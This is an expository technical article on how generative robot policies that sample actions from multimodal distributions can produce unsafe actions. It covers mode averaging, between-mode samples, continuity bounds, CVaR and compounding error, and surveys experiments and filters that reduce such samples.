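# Safety risks of sampling actions from multimodal generative policies

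## What a multimodal generative policy is, and how a sampled action can be unsafe

In robot learning, a policy is a function that takes an observation, such as camera images and the robot's joint angles, and returns an action, such as a target position for the gripper. A generative policy turns each observation into a probability distribution over actions and draws one action from it at random. The distribution is multimodal if it has several separate peaks, called modes, each of which usually corresponds to one way of doing the task. Elsewhere in machine learning, "multimodal" instead describes a system that handles several kinds of input, such as images and text.

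Random sampling is a safety concern because the policy can send the robot along different paths given the same observation. A path it samples once in a hundred calls may never have appeared in testing.

Most of these policies come from imitation learning, which *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) defines as learning a policy from a collection of demonstrations. In behaviour cloning, its most direct form, people operate the robot, software records pairs of observations and actions, and supervised learning fits a policy to the pairs. The method needs no explicit cost or reward function, so it has no term that penalises collisions, and the policy avoids them only as far as the demonstrators did.

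Demonstrators often respond to the same observation in different ways. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) gives three causes: experts have different styles, some choices are equally good, and some factors that influenced the expert are missing from the observation. Its standard example is inverse kinematics, which means finding joint angles that put a robot's hand at a given point. An arm can often reach the same point with different sets of angles that no continuous series of solutions connects. More skilled demonstrators would not remove the ambiguity because, as Tedrake points out, even optimal control policies are in general not unique.

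*MOSS* (Ma, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode as a family of action sequences that follow the same qualitative strategy, such as approaching an object from the left. Datres and colleagues define it more strictly. For a given observation, the demonstrated actions must fall into a finite number of sets, with a distance greater than zero between any two of them. The gaps between these sets matter for safety because they contain no demonstrated actions.

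### The obstacle example

Suppose a robot must drive past an obstacle that occupies the sideways positions from −0.5 to 0.5. The robot's action is a single number, the position at which it passes. In 55% of the demonstrations it passes on the left, at −1, and in 44% on the right, at +1. In the remaining 1% it goes to +3 and hits a shelf. The distribution of demonstrated positions has a very narrow peak at each of these three values, so practically no demonstration lies between them.

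The figures are invented, but the situation is familiar in the literature. *Source-Lifted Flow Matching for Intervenable Multimodal Imitation* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses an obstacle with demonstrations on both sides to explain why a policy should preserve both alternatives instead of averaging them.

### How a regression policy produces an action

A regression policy returns one predicted action for each observation. In training, the network receives an observation o from the data, predicts an action π(o), and pays a penalty equal to the squared distance from the demonstrated action a. The training loss is the average penalty:

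L = E ‖π(o) − a‖²

At deployment there is no randomness. The robot's computer runs the network once and the robot executes the result.

The prediction that minimises this loss is the mean of the demonstrated actions for that observation. In the obstacle example, the mean is 0.55 × (−1) + 0.44 × 1 + 0.01 × 3 = −0.08, which is almost the middle of the obstacle. A perfectly trained regression policy would hit the obstacle on every attempt, even though nobody demonstrated that action. A single test run would therefore expose the error.

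### How a flow-matching policy produces an action

Flow matching also trains a network with a squared error, but the network predicts a velocity instead of an action. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, set out the procedure in a form that fits most current robot policies. Each training step takes a demonstrated action a with its observation o, draws a vector z of Gaussian noise, and picks a time t between 0 and 1. It then forms a point on the straight line from the noise to the action, I = t·a + (1 − t)·z. Anything moving along that line at constant speed has velocity a − z, and the network b learns to predict this velocity from the point, the time and the observation:

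L = E ‖b(I, t, o) − (a − z)‖²

To produce an action, the policy draws fresh noise and follows the predicted velocities from t = 0 to t = 1 in a few steps. Each step adds the step size times the velocity to the current point (Euler's method). The robot model in *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) takes ten steps of size 0.1.

In the obstacle example, a perfect network would predict the velocity (â − x)/(1 − t) at point x and time t, where â is the average of the three demonstrated positions, each weighted by its probability given x and t. If the initial noise is z = 1, the first step moves the point left to 0.89, because the noise carries no information about any mode and â therefore starts at the overall mean of −0.08, the same number that the regression policy returns. As t grows, the point's location becomes more informative. Halfway through, â has risen to about 0.85 and the path turns back to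 the right. Over the ten steps, the point moves through 0.89, 0.80, 0.72, 0.67, 0.66, 0.69, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.92 to 1.00, a safe pass on the right. The flow policy also averages over the modes, but it does so early, while the point is still mostly noise, and â then approaches a single mode.

Pan and colleagues note that the finished policy is a deterministic function of the initial noise and the observation, so for a given observation, all the randomness in the action comes from the noise. Ma and colleagues prove that, if the flow reproduces the action distribution exactly, each mode has its own region of the noise space, and the probability of drawing noise from that region equals the probability of the mode. With one-dimensional actions, the regions are easy to find because paths cannot cross. Noise below about 0.13 leads to −1, noise between 0.13 and 2.33 leads to +1, and noise above 2.33,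 which a standard Gaussian produces 1% of the time, leads to the shelf.

Diffusion policies work similarly. The network learns to predict the noise added to demonstrated actions during training. Sampling then removes noise over many steps, and some versions add a little fresh noise at each step. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) point out in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* that one can convert a diffusion policy into a flow policy when running it, so most of what applies to flow policies also applies to diffusion policies.

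A diffusion model made this approach popular in robotics. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reported an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods across 15 manipulation tasks, and named the ability to express multimodal distributions as one of the method's key advantages. In one task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block and can go around it on either side. The diffusion policy learned both routes and kept to one within each attempt, while two older methods favoured one side and a third failed to commit to either. Pan and colleagues argue that the ability to represent several modes does not explain the better scores.

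### Action chunks and vision-language-action models

Real policies usually return an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, and the robot executes part of it before calling the policy again. Chi and colleagues explain that this helps when there are several modes, because if the policy sampled each movement separately, consecutive movements could come from different modes and the robot would jitter between them. The movements within a chunk are consistent with each other. In the obstacle example, the single number stands for a whole chunk.

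The problem recurs where one chunk meets the next. Black and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that is following a chunk above an obstacle when the policy produces a new one that goes below it. Switching abruptly requires very high acceleration. Blending the two chunks, a common way to smooth the motion, reduces the acceleration but produces poor actions, because the average of two good chunks can still head for the obstacle.

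How often the policy randomly samples a new chunk also depends on how many commands the robot executes from each one. Black and colleagues cite a target of 50 commands per second for the robot model π0. If a robot running at that rate executes 16 commands from each chunk, its policy samples about three chunks per second.

The largest policies of this kind are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which developers build by adapting a pretrained image-and-text model to control a robot that follows instructions in words. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with about 5 billion parameters, of which 860 million form an "action expert", a smaller network that generates the chunk by flow matching. For π0.7's predecessor π0.5, *Finetuning VLAs for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives a chunk of 32 steps with 32 numbers each, so the initial noise is a vector of 1,024 random numbers.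 In November 2026 Google DeepMind introduced a new VLA, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, called the company's most capable. Instead of using flow matching, the earlier Google models that Tedrake describes divide each coordinate of the action into 256 bins and predict the bin as a language model predicts a word, so they too learn probabilities over several options.

### Three ways for sampling to go wrong

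**Drawing a rare unsafe mode.** In the obstacle example, one in a hundred demonstrations goes into the shelf, so a flow policy that has learned its data perfectly sends the robot there once in a hundred draws. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) warns that defective demonstrations can add harmful modes. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) found in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* that successful demonstrations can add them too. In one of their examples, a person successfully picks up a spoon by the edge of its head, but a robot using the same grip is prone to drop it. They trained a policy on all the demonstrations, ran it, trained a classifier to tell its successes from its failures, and used the classifier to discard unreliable demonstrations. Policies trained on the rest succeeded 15 to 35 percentage points more often. The failures in this study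 were failed tasks, not injuries or damage, but the same mechanism can produce unsafe actions.

Some developers deliberately keep bad examples in the training data. Ai and colleagues include failed attempts in the data for π0.7 and label them with, among other things, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a marker for mistakes. At deployment, the operator can prompt the model for high quality and no mistakes. In the example, this approach would leave the trips to the shelf in the data, and safety would depend on how reliably the prompt stops the policy from repeating them.

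**Drawing a between-mode sample.** Noise just below 0.13 should lead to −1 and noise just above it to +1. A flow that changes smoothly with the noise cannot jump from one to the other, so a thin band of noise around 0.13 has to lead to positions in between. With exact transport, this band has practically no probability. A trained network is smoother than the ideal, so the band is wider. Ma and colleagues attribute this to too few demonstrations, imbalance between the modes, limited network capacity and too few integration steps. Datres and colleagues call such regions bridges, and show that a sampler covering many well-separated modes needs either very sharp transitions or substantial bridges.

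The result resembles the regression policy's mistake, but it happens only on some draws, so a short test can miss it. A sample between modes isn't always dangerous. One at 0.7 would clear the obstacle, although nobody demonstrated that action. The danger depends on what lies between the modes, and when demonstrators have split into two groups to avoid something, that obstacle lies between them.

**A policy can lose a mode that later turns out to be the only safe one.** In mode collapse, the trained policy stops producing a mode that was in its data. Suppose a policy has lost +1 and +3 and always passes at −1. It now looks safer than the demonstrations, because its samples never reach the shelf or fall between modes. If a box then blocks the left side, the right side is still open, but the policy never samples it. Datres and colleagues make the same point about inverse kinematics, where keeping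 only one set of solutions removes alternatives that the arm may need when an obstacle or a joint limit rules that set out.

This complicates the obvious remedies for the other two failures. Filtering the demonstrations down to one strategy, or always returning the same predicted action, can remove both the shelf and the bridge, but it leaves the policy with no second option when the scene changes. Collapse can also happen unintentionally, and Ma and colleagues list imbalanced data as one cause. Their remedy gives each mode a separate source of noise. When they tested it on data split 10 to 90 between two modes and requested the rarer mode, they got it more than 90% of the time.

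### Unsafe in itself, or unsafe because something changed

Driving into the shelf was already unsafe when the demonstrators did it, whereas passing at −1 became unsafe only when the box arrived. *CS-Pi* (Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani, 2026) studies the second kind of case. In its example, a robot must open a drawer with a wine glass left beside it, and no demonstration contained a glass. The paper defines the safe set as all actions that satisfy the stated constraint, which here is not touching the glass. It calls an action plausible if it remains likely under the trained policy.

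An action's plausibility under the policy is independent of its safety. With the box in place, −1 is the most plausible action, and it causes a collision. The box raises the probability that a single draw is unsafe from 0.01 to 0.56, although the policy has not changed. An action can also be safe but implausible, like an arm movement that clears the glass but never reaches the drawer handle. Bhattacharya and colleagues therefore aim for the policy's distribution with the unsafe actions removed and the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. Without the box, that distribution would put about 56% on −1 and 44% on +1. With the box, only +1 would remain.

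Better data could solve the shelf problem before the robot is switched on, but the box problem must be corrected when the action is sampled. The correction can use guidance, which pushes each sampling step along the gradient of a cost, projection, which moves the finished action to the nearest point of the safe set, or rejection, which discards unsafe actions and draws again.

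## What the mathematics says about averaging, sampling and repeated draws

### Why squared error gives the mean and absolute error the median

Fix one observation and let c be the single action that a regression policy returns for it. Write μ for the mean of the demonstrated actions a. Expanding the square splits the expected loss into two parts:

E (c − a)² = (c − μ)² + E (a − μ)²

The cross term vanishes because a − μ averages to zero. The last term is the variance of the demonstrations, which does not depend on c, and the remaining term is zero only at c = μ. The same calculation applies to each observation separately, so a flexible enough network with unlimited data returns the mean action for each observation, called the conditional mean.

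In the obstacle example, μ is −0.08 and the variance is 1.07. A policy that always returns −0.08 therefore has an expected loss of 1.07, even though it hits the obstacle. Policies that always pass safely at −1 or +1 have higher expected losses, 1.92 and 2.24 respectively. More demonstrations in the same proportions would not change this order.

Training with the absolute error |c − a| gives a different result. Moving c slightly to the right increases its distance from each demonstration on its left and decreases its distance from each one on its right by the same amount, so the loss is lowest at the median. At any position between −1 and +1, 55% of the demonstrations lie to the left and 45% to the right, so moving left reduces the loss until c reaches −1. The policy therefore returns −1 and passes safely.

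The median avoids the obstacle only because of the proportion of demonstrators who passed on each side. If exactly half had passed on each side, every position from −1 to +1 would have the same expected loss, including those inside the obstacle. If 49% had passed on each side and 2% had driven into the obstacle at 0, the median would be 0.

When an action has more than one coordinate, the median can be an action that nobody demonstrated. Suppose a gripper must get past an obstacle centred at sideways position 0 and height 0. A third of the demonstrations pass on the left at (−1, 0), a third on the right at (1, 0) and a third above at (0, 1). A network that minimises the absolute error in each coordinate returns the median of each coordinate, which is (0, 0), the centre of the obstacle. A network that minimises the straight-line distance returns about (0, 0.58), which clears an obstacle whose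 top is at height 0.5 by only 0.08.

### Why a continuous sampler must put some samples in the gap

For a fixed observation, let g(z) be the action that a flow policy produces from the noise vector z, and suppose that g is continuous. If one noise vector produces −1 and another produces +1, the straight line between them stays within the noise space, and the action changes continuously along it. By the intermediate value theorem, the action passes through every position between −1 and +1, including the middle of the obstacle.

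If a noise vector z leads to position 0, continuity ensures that all noise vectors close enough to z lead to positions within 0.5 of 0. The noise vectors that cause a collision therefore include a small ball around z. Although any single vector has probability zero, Gaussian noise falls in such a ball with positive probability, so the policy will sometimes sample a collision.

When an action has several coordinates, the path from one mode to the other can bend around the obstacle, so the samples between the modes may all be harmless. Some noise values still produce actions that belong to neither mode, because the path's distance from the left mode grows continuously from zero to at least the width of the gap.

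Fall, Diop and Daoudi (2026) argue in *Morphological Flow Matching* that a one-step generator cannot turn a Gaussian into a distribution with separate pieces, because a continuous map sends a connected set onto a connected set. *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026) applies this argument to flow matching and to diffusion models that add no fresh noise, since both use smooth, invertible maps, which preserve the number of pieces. According to the paper, the resulting bridges between pieces can represent physically forbidden states, such as a particle inside a barrier. Real demonstrations scatter a little, so the gaps between them may not be completely empty. *One-Step Generative Flows from Unpaired Data* (2026) proves a similar impossibility for one-step flows in one dimension when the target distribution is only nearly disconnected.

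A sampler can avoid producing samples between modes by using a discontinuous map. Fall and colleagues built a one-step map from a network whose gradient can be discontinuous. On a mixture of eight Gaussians, it separated the modes, while three methods with continuous maps produced samples that connected them. Using separate noise sources, as Ma and colleagues do, is another option because the choice between sources is discrete.

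Regression policies have the same problem when the observation changes. Suppose every demonstrator passes the obstacle on the nearer side, so that each starting position has only one mode. A policy that is continuous in the starting position returns −1 for a robot starting far to the left and +1 for one starting far to the right. From some starting position in between, the robot drives into the obstacle on every attempt.

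### How much probability the gap must receive

A limit on how steeply the action changes with the noise gives a minimum risk, which continuity alone does not. If the slope of g never exceeds 100, crossing the obstacle, which has width 1, takes a noise interval at least 0.01 wide. This interval lies near 0.13, where the standard Gaussian has a density of about 0.4, so at least about 0.4% of draws, or one in 250, hit the obstacle. Reducing the risk below one in a million would take a slope of about 400,000.

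The share of draws that land between two modes also depends on how probability is split between them. The boundary between +1 and the shelf at +3 lies at a noise value of 2.33, and values near there are much rarer. At the same slope, the minimum share of draws that land in this gap is only 0.05%, although the gap is twice as wide.

For noise and actions with many coordinates, the Lipschitz constant replaces the slope. It is the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that produced it. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, proved a lower bound that depends on this constant, written Lip(g). Let A be any set of actions and p the probability that a sample lies in it. Then

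P(sample outside A but within distance r of it) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r / Lip(g)) − p

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below x. If A contains every position to the left of the obstacle, p is 0.55, r is 1 and Lip(g) is 100, the right-hand side is again 0.4%. The number of coordinates does not appear in the formula, so the bound is as strong for the 1,024 noise numbers of π0.5 as for a single one. Salmona and colleagues caution that dimension can still have an indirect effect, because distances between modes tend to grow with the number of coordinates.

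They also calculated how steep the map must be to reproduce two modes exactly. For two equally likely Gaussian peaks of standard deviation σ whose centres are a distance D apart, the requirement is

Lip(g) ≥ σ exp(D² / 8σ²)

With peaks at −1 and +1, the required slope is about 750 for σ = 0.25, 54,000 for σ = 0.2 and 5 × 10²⁰ for σ = 0.1. A network that is not steep enough has to distort the distribution, for example by widening the peaks, filling the gap or dropping a mode.

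Salmona and colleagues claim, on experimental evidence, that diffusion models escape this limitation. They trained three kinds of generator on two Gaussian peaks. Of the two that apply their network once per sample, the variational autoencoder filled the space between the peaks and the generative adversarial network lost part of the distribution. The diffusion model did neither, although its network had a fairly small Lipschitz constant. They write that this is probably because a diffusion model applies its network many times. The slopes of successive steps multiply, so ten steps that each stretch distances by a factor of 1.6 together stretch them by a factor of about 110. In a continuous-time flow the growth is exponential, so a velocity field with a Lipschitz constant of 4.6 can produce a noise-to-action map with a slope of e^4.6, or about 100. *Distribution estimation via Flow Matching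 with Lipschitz guarantees* (2025) treats this exponential factor as one of the main difficulties in analysing flow matching.

A diffusion or flow policy can make the bridges between modes very thin with an ordinary network, but it cannot remove them, because the complete sampler is still a continuous function of all the noise it uses and the bound applies to that function. In tests on images of two handwritten digits, the diffusion model also got the proportions of the two modes wrong. The same kind of error in a robot policy could make a rare unsafe mode more common than it was in the demonstrations.

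A proposition from 2026 approaches the gap through the score, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the probability density and is what a diffusion network learns. Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, assume that the model's score near the data has a magnitude of at most S and a Lipschitz constant of L. At a point x whose distance from the data is δ, the model's density then satisfies

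p(x) ≥ C exp(−Sδ − Lδ²/2)

where C is the lowest density that the model gives to any point in the data region. The proof follows a straight line from the nearest data point to x. The log-density starts at log C or higher, it falls at a rate of at most S to begin with, and this rate can rise by at most L per unit of distance. With S = 5 and L = 10, the density half a unit from the data is at least 2.4% of C. Doubling both constants lowers that minimum to 0.06%.

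Bhosale and colleagues conclude that overly smooth scores cause samples off the data. In a one-dimensional test with three peaks, stronger weight regularisation made the learned score smoother and produced more samples between the peaks. A training penalty on smoothness reduced implausible images by up to about 25%. The inequality shows that a smooth score forces some density into the gap between peaks, but it doesn't show that a steeper score will reduce that density. A steeper score only permits less density there, and one that is steep in the wrong place would still leave samples in the gap.

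### Unsafe draws over a whole run

Suppose each decision has the same probability p of being unsafe and the draws are independent. All n decisions are safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

P(at least one unsafe action) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each draw independently has a probability p = 0.01 of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe draw in n = 200 is 87%. A policy that samples three action chunks per second makes 200 draws in just over a minute. To keep the risk over all 200 draws below 1%, p would have to be about 0.00005, or one unsafe draw in 20,000.

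Correlation between the draws can change this figure greatly. If a robot faces the obstacle 200 times but draws its initial noise once and reuses it, it hits the shelf all 200 times in 1% of runs and never in the other 99%. If it redraws the noise after every 20 decisions, a run contains ten independent draws and the risk of at least one hit is 9.6%. The average number of unsafe actions per run is two in every case, but correlation concentrates them in fewer runs.

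Differences between scenes have a similar effect. If p is 0.02 in half of all scenes and zero in the rest, the average is still 0.01, but only 49% of runs contain an unsafe action. A formula that holds for any kind of dependence uses h_t, the probability that decision t is unsafe given that all earlier ones were safe:

P(at least one unsafe action) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

A robot that has already made 100 safe decisions is probably in one of the safe scenes, so h_t falls as the run goes on. With negative correlation, h_t rises instead. For example, a sampler that stepped through 100 evenly spread noise values, one per decision, would hit the shelf in every run of 100 decisions. Without any assumption about dependence, we know only that the risk over n decisions lies between p and the smaller of np and 1.

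Counting every draw as an equally risky decision can overstate the total risk. After a robot has committed to passing on the left, for example, the next few observations may leave only one sensible mode, so those draws add little risk.

### The average over the worst cases

A probability of failure leaves out how bad the failures are, and an average cost can hide a rare disaster. Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, point out that a diffusion planner with strong average performance can still produce an occasional dangerous trajectory. They therefore use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over a chosen worst fraction α of outcomes. Besbes and Rieger (2026), in *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?*, give a standard formula for a random cost X:

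CVaR = min over t of { t + E[max(X − t, 0)] / α }

The minimising t is the cutoff cost at which the worst fraction α of outcomes begins. If many outcomes have exactly this cost, CVaR includes only enough of them to make up the fraction α.

Suppose hitting the shelf has a cost of 1, every other outcome has a cost of 0, and 1% of draws hit the shelf. The average cost is 0.01. The worst 5% of draws consist of the 1% that hit the shelf and another 4% with zero cost, so the CVaR at α = 0.05 is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. At α = 0.01 or any smaller fraction, it is 1. With only two possible costs, CVaR adds no information beyond the failure probability, but it does when failures differ in severity. If 0.9% of draws brush the shelf at a cost of 1 and 0.1% break it at a cost of 50, the average cost is 0.059, but the CVaR over the worst 1% is 5.9.

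**Randomising over actions cannot lower CVaR when the cost distribution of each action is known.** Besbes and Rieger's proof is short. Write φ(x, t) for the expression in braces when the policy takes action x. If the policy picks x with probability w(x), independently of what happens next, then

CVaR of the mixture = min over t of Σ w(x) φ(x, t) ≥ Σ w(x) · min over t of φ(x, t)

The inequality holds because the mixture's CVaR uses one cutoff for all actions, while the right-hand side uses the best cutoff for each action. The right-hand side is the average of the actions' separate CVaRs, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Always taking the action with the smallest CVaR is therefore at least as good as any mixture.

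Mixing actions can increase risk even when all the actions are equally good. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a loss of 1, while another gives a loss of 2 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0. Each has a CVaR of 1, where CVaR is the average loss over the worst half of outcomes. Choosing the first action with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 3/4 gives a CVaR of 5/4.

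In the obstacle example, always passing at −1 has a CVaR of 0, and sampling has a CVaR of 0.2 at α = 0.05 even if the sampler has no bridges. The theorem favours the best single action, but training on squared error doesn't find it. The regression policy outputs −0.08 instead of −1, and its CVaR is 1 if hitting the obstacle also counts as a loss of 1.

Whether randomising between actions lowers risk also depends on the risk measure. *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes through a Distributional Lens* (2022) uses the larger of two scores that combine the mean with CVaR at two different levels. Under that measure, a policy that chooses by a fair coin between two actions, each with a risk of 1.4, has a risk of 1.2. For decisions over several steps, *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* (2012) shows that randomised policies can be strictly better under some risk measures,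 but that deterministic rules suffice when each step uses CVaR.

Uncertainty about the cost distribution can also favour randomising. *Dice-sion Making under Uncertainty* shows that, for any measure that is averse to such uncertainty and meets a mild continuity condition, there is a decision problem in which a random choice beats every fixed one. Suppose a box will block either the left or the right, and the designer doesn't know which. In the worst case, a policy that always goes left is certain to collide, while one that picks a side with equal probability collides half the time. But if the designer uses the CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes, both policies score 1, the same as a certain collision.

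### How errors compound when actions are continuous

Each action changes what the robot observes next, so a small error can carry it to a state that the demonstrations do not cover, where the next error may be larger. This is called compounding error. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) analyses it for a system in which the current state and action fully determine the next state. The learner does not know the rule that determines the next state. It receives n demonstrations from a smooth, deterministic expert and cannot practise or ask for more. Because the expert is deterministic, the demonstrations have only one mode at each state.

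Their main theorem concerns stable systems, in which the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially, both under the expert's control and with no control at all. They constructed a family of such systems in which a learner can reduce its error on the expert's own states to some small ε, but errors still grow when the policy runs. For any method that returns a smooth deterministic policy, some system in the family has an expected cost after H steps of at least a constant times 1.05^H · ε, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. Adding random noise does not help if the noise has the same distribution in every state.

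The proof uses two systems that produce identical demonstrations but need opposite corrections. In a simplified version, the current error is a single number x. After the action u, the error becomes 1.1x + u in the plus case and −1.1x + u in the minus case, and the learner has no information about which case applies. The action u = −1.1x removes the error in one step in the plus case, but multiplies it by −2.2 in the minus case. Every smooth deterministic policy makes small errors grow in at least one of the two cases.

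A policy with two modes can get around this by choosing between u = 1.1x and u = −1.1x with equal probability at each step. In either case, half of the draws remove the error permanently and the other half make it 2.2 times as large. After five steps, the error is zero in 97% of runs and about 52 times its original size in the remaining 3%. A policy that always returned the mean of the two actions, u = 0, would leave an error of 1.6 times the original size in every run, which is also the sampler's average. When the penalty for error is capped, as in the paper, the sampler does better in the long run because the chance that any error survives halves at every step. For a robot near people, the rare large deviation may matter more.

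The theorem for multimodal policies covers stochastic policies with smooth means, including most mixtures of several modes, and uses an error measure that gives large errors extra weight. The error can still grow as 1.05^H, but only up to a ceiling. This ceiling falls as the learner receives more demonstrations, although more slowly than ε does, whereas the ceiling for smooth deterministic policies does not fall with more data. In the multimodal case, the growth also comes from very unlikely events. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the result cannot be substantially strengthened for this family of systems.

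Two further theorems show that error growth depends heavily on the system and the data. If the system may be unstable without control and the state has enough dimensions, errors can grow as 2^H for every policy, regardless of how it samples or uses its history. If instead the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, ordinary behaviour cloning with a smooth deterministic policy keeps error growth roughly proportional to H.

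In simulations of the hard stable system, cloning with squared error did worst, a diffusion policy did better, and executing chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. The demonstrations had only one mode, so the diffusion policy's advantage did not come from representing several strategies. Both random actions and no action eventually beat every learned policy, because the system settles down if left alone.

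*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) presents chunking, along with more varied demonstrations, as a remedy for compounding error. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that errors can grow as 2^H for a policy that predicts one action at a time, and as (k + 1)^(H/k) for one that predicts chunks of k actions. For H = 32 and k = 8, these are about 4.3 billion and 6,600. Policies that choose each action separately, but from an older observation, do about as well as chunked ones. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from predicting actions from past states rather than from making fewer decisions.

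### What the theorems leave open about trained networks

Calculating a failure rate from the continuity argument requires the sampler's slope where it crosses the gap. An upper limit on the slope gives only a minimum rate. A network whose slope reaches a million for some noise vectors could still have a slope of 5 at the crossing, near a noise value of 0.13, which would make about 8% of its draws hit the obstacle. Salmona and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on the distance between the generated and true distributions are not tight either.

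The theorems on compounding error concern worst cases. They prove that certain systems exist, but not how many real robots resemble them, and the factor 1.05 comes from the construction rather than from measurements of a robot. A policy can therefore succeed on a real arm without contradicting the theorems, or fail for a reason other than the one they describe.

The result about the conditional mean has a different limitation, because it assumes that the network is trained on the whole distribution of actions for each observation. The same camera image hardly ever occurs twice, so each one in the training set usually comes with a single action. A large enough network could fit all of these actions exactly, with zero training loss. The loss function does not determine how the network generalises from similar images, so for a new image it could return an average of the modes or something close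 to one of them.

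## Experiments on trained samplers when the correct modes are known

Researchers measure how often a trained network samples between modes by training it on data from a distribution they chose, then checking every sample against that distribution. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) did this for diffusion models in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* and called the failure "mode interpolation". They used numbers and images, not robot actions.

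### How often samples fall between modes

Their simplest dataset contains 50,000 numbers drawn from three equally likely Gaussian peaks at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. They trained a diffusion model with 1,000 denoising steps on these numbers and drew 100 million samples from it. The same number of draws from the true distribution would produce on average only 0.2 samples more than six standard deviations from every peak, so nearly every sample that far out is an error by the model. The model produced samples in the gaps between peaks, and they became rarer with distance from the peaks.

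More training data, more denoising steps and a wider gap between peaks each reduced these errors. When Aithal and colleagues moved the third peak from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell between the peaks at 2 and 4 than between the peaks at 1 and 2. This is consistent with the bound of Salmona and colleagues, which requires a wider gap to receive more probability at the same slope, because a trained sampler can be steeper where the gap is wider.

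The study presents these effects as histograms, but later work on similar data gives rates. Bhosale and colleagues found 0.0052% of samples outside the six-standard-deviation limit for three one-dimensional peaks 0.5 apart, and 1.18% for a grid of 25 two-dimensional peaks. Chandran, Anumasa and Liu (2025), in *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models*, counted 250 between-mode samples in 100,000 (0.25%) for peaks at 1, 2 and 3. That is almost 50 times Bhosale and colleagues' one-dimensional rate, even though both datasets have three narrow peaks. The studies differ in peak spacing, training and the exact threshold for an error, so neither rate is a good guess for a robot policy.

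In the original experiment on the 25-peak grid, the model generated between-mode samples only between nearest neighbours. When Aithal and colleagues rotated the grid into a diamond, the lines of between-mode samples rotated with it. If a robot policy behaves the same way, the main danger is an obstacle between two similar strategies.

To find the cause, they replaced the network with the true score, which has an exact formula for Gaussian peaks, and ran the sampler again. It produced no samples between the peaks. The sampling procedure can therefore keep the peaks apart, and the errors come from the score the network learned. In the last 20 or so steps, the learned score changed gradually between the peaks, where the true score changes abruptly.

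That jump has to become much sharper as the noise shrinks. The network is a denoiser, so it predicts a clean value from a noisy one. If the clean values have two equally likely peaks, at 1 and 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the ideal prediction shifts from mostly 1 to mostly 2 as the noisy value increases by about 1. By the end of sampling, the same shift has to happen over an increase of 0.01. A network that shifts more gradually predicts values near 1.5 for points near the middle, and some samples end up there.

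### The trajectory-variance filter

At every step of sampling, the denoiser makes a new prediction of the final result. Aithal and colleagues noticed that these predictions settle down towards the end for good samples but keep changing for between-mode ones. Their filter records the predictions x̂₁, …, x̂ₙ over a window of steps, such as the last 15, and computes their variance around the mean x̄:

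V = (1/n) Σ (x̂ᵢ − x̄)²

It then discards samples whose V exceeds a threshold. On the three peaks, the filter removed 95% of the bad samples and kept 98% of the good ones. On the 25-peak grid, it removed 96% and kept 95%. Another test used images that may contain a triangle, a square and a pentagon, but never two of the same shape. A diffusion model trained on these images broke the rule about 5% of the time, and the filter removed 95% of the violations while keeping 95% of the valid images. On photographs of hands, where the errors were missing or extra fingers, it removed 80% of the bad samples and kept 81% of the good ones.

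If such a filter performed as it did on the grid, at an error rate of 1.18% it would discard about 6% of all samples. Four in five of those would be valid, because bad samples are rare. The error rate among the remaining samples would fall to about one in 2,000.

Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025) retested the filter in *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* and found it much weaker. On a 25-peak grid, discarding the 5% of samples with the highest variance removed between 35% and 71% of the bad samples, depending on how long they had trained the model. On two sets of shape images and on the hands, discarding the 10% of images with the highest variance removed 12%, 18% and 9% of the bad ones, compared with about 10% if the images had been discarded at random.

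The number of steps may explain part of the difference. Triaridis and colleagues generated their images in 25 or 50 steps, while Aithal and colleagues used 250 for the shapes and 500 for the hands. A robot policy that takes ten steps would give the filter even fewer predictions to compare.

### Remedies that sharpen the score

**Dynamic guidance** changes the samples while the model is producing them. At each step, a classifier identifies the mode the noisy sample most resembles, and the sampler moves the sample towards that mode along the classifier's gradient, so the target can change from step to step. Triaridis and colleagues report 70% to 76% fewer bad samples on the 25-peak grid, 73% to 74% fewer on the shapes and 45% fewer on the hands. They found that ordinary classifier guidance, which fixes the target at the start, reduced errors by only 11% on one set of shapes and slightly increased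 them on the other. They suggest that a fixed target may be far from where the initial noise would lead, so the sampler needs large corrections and can miss.

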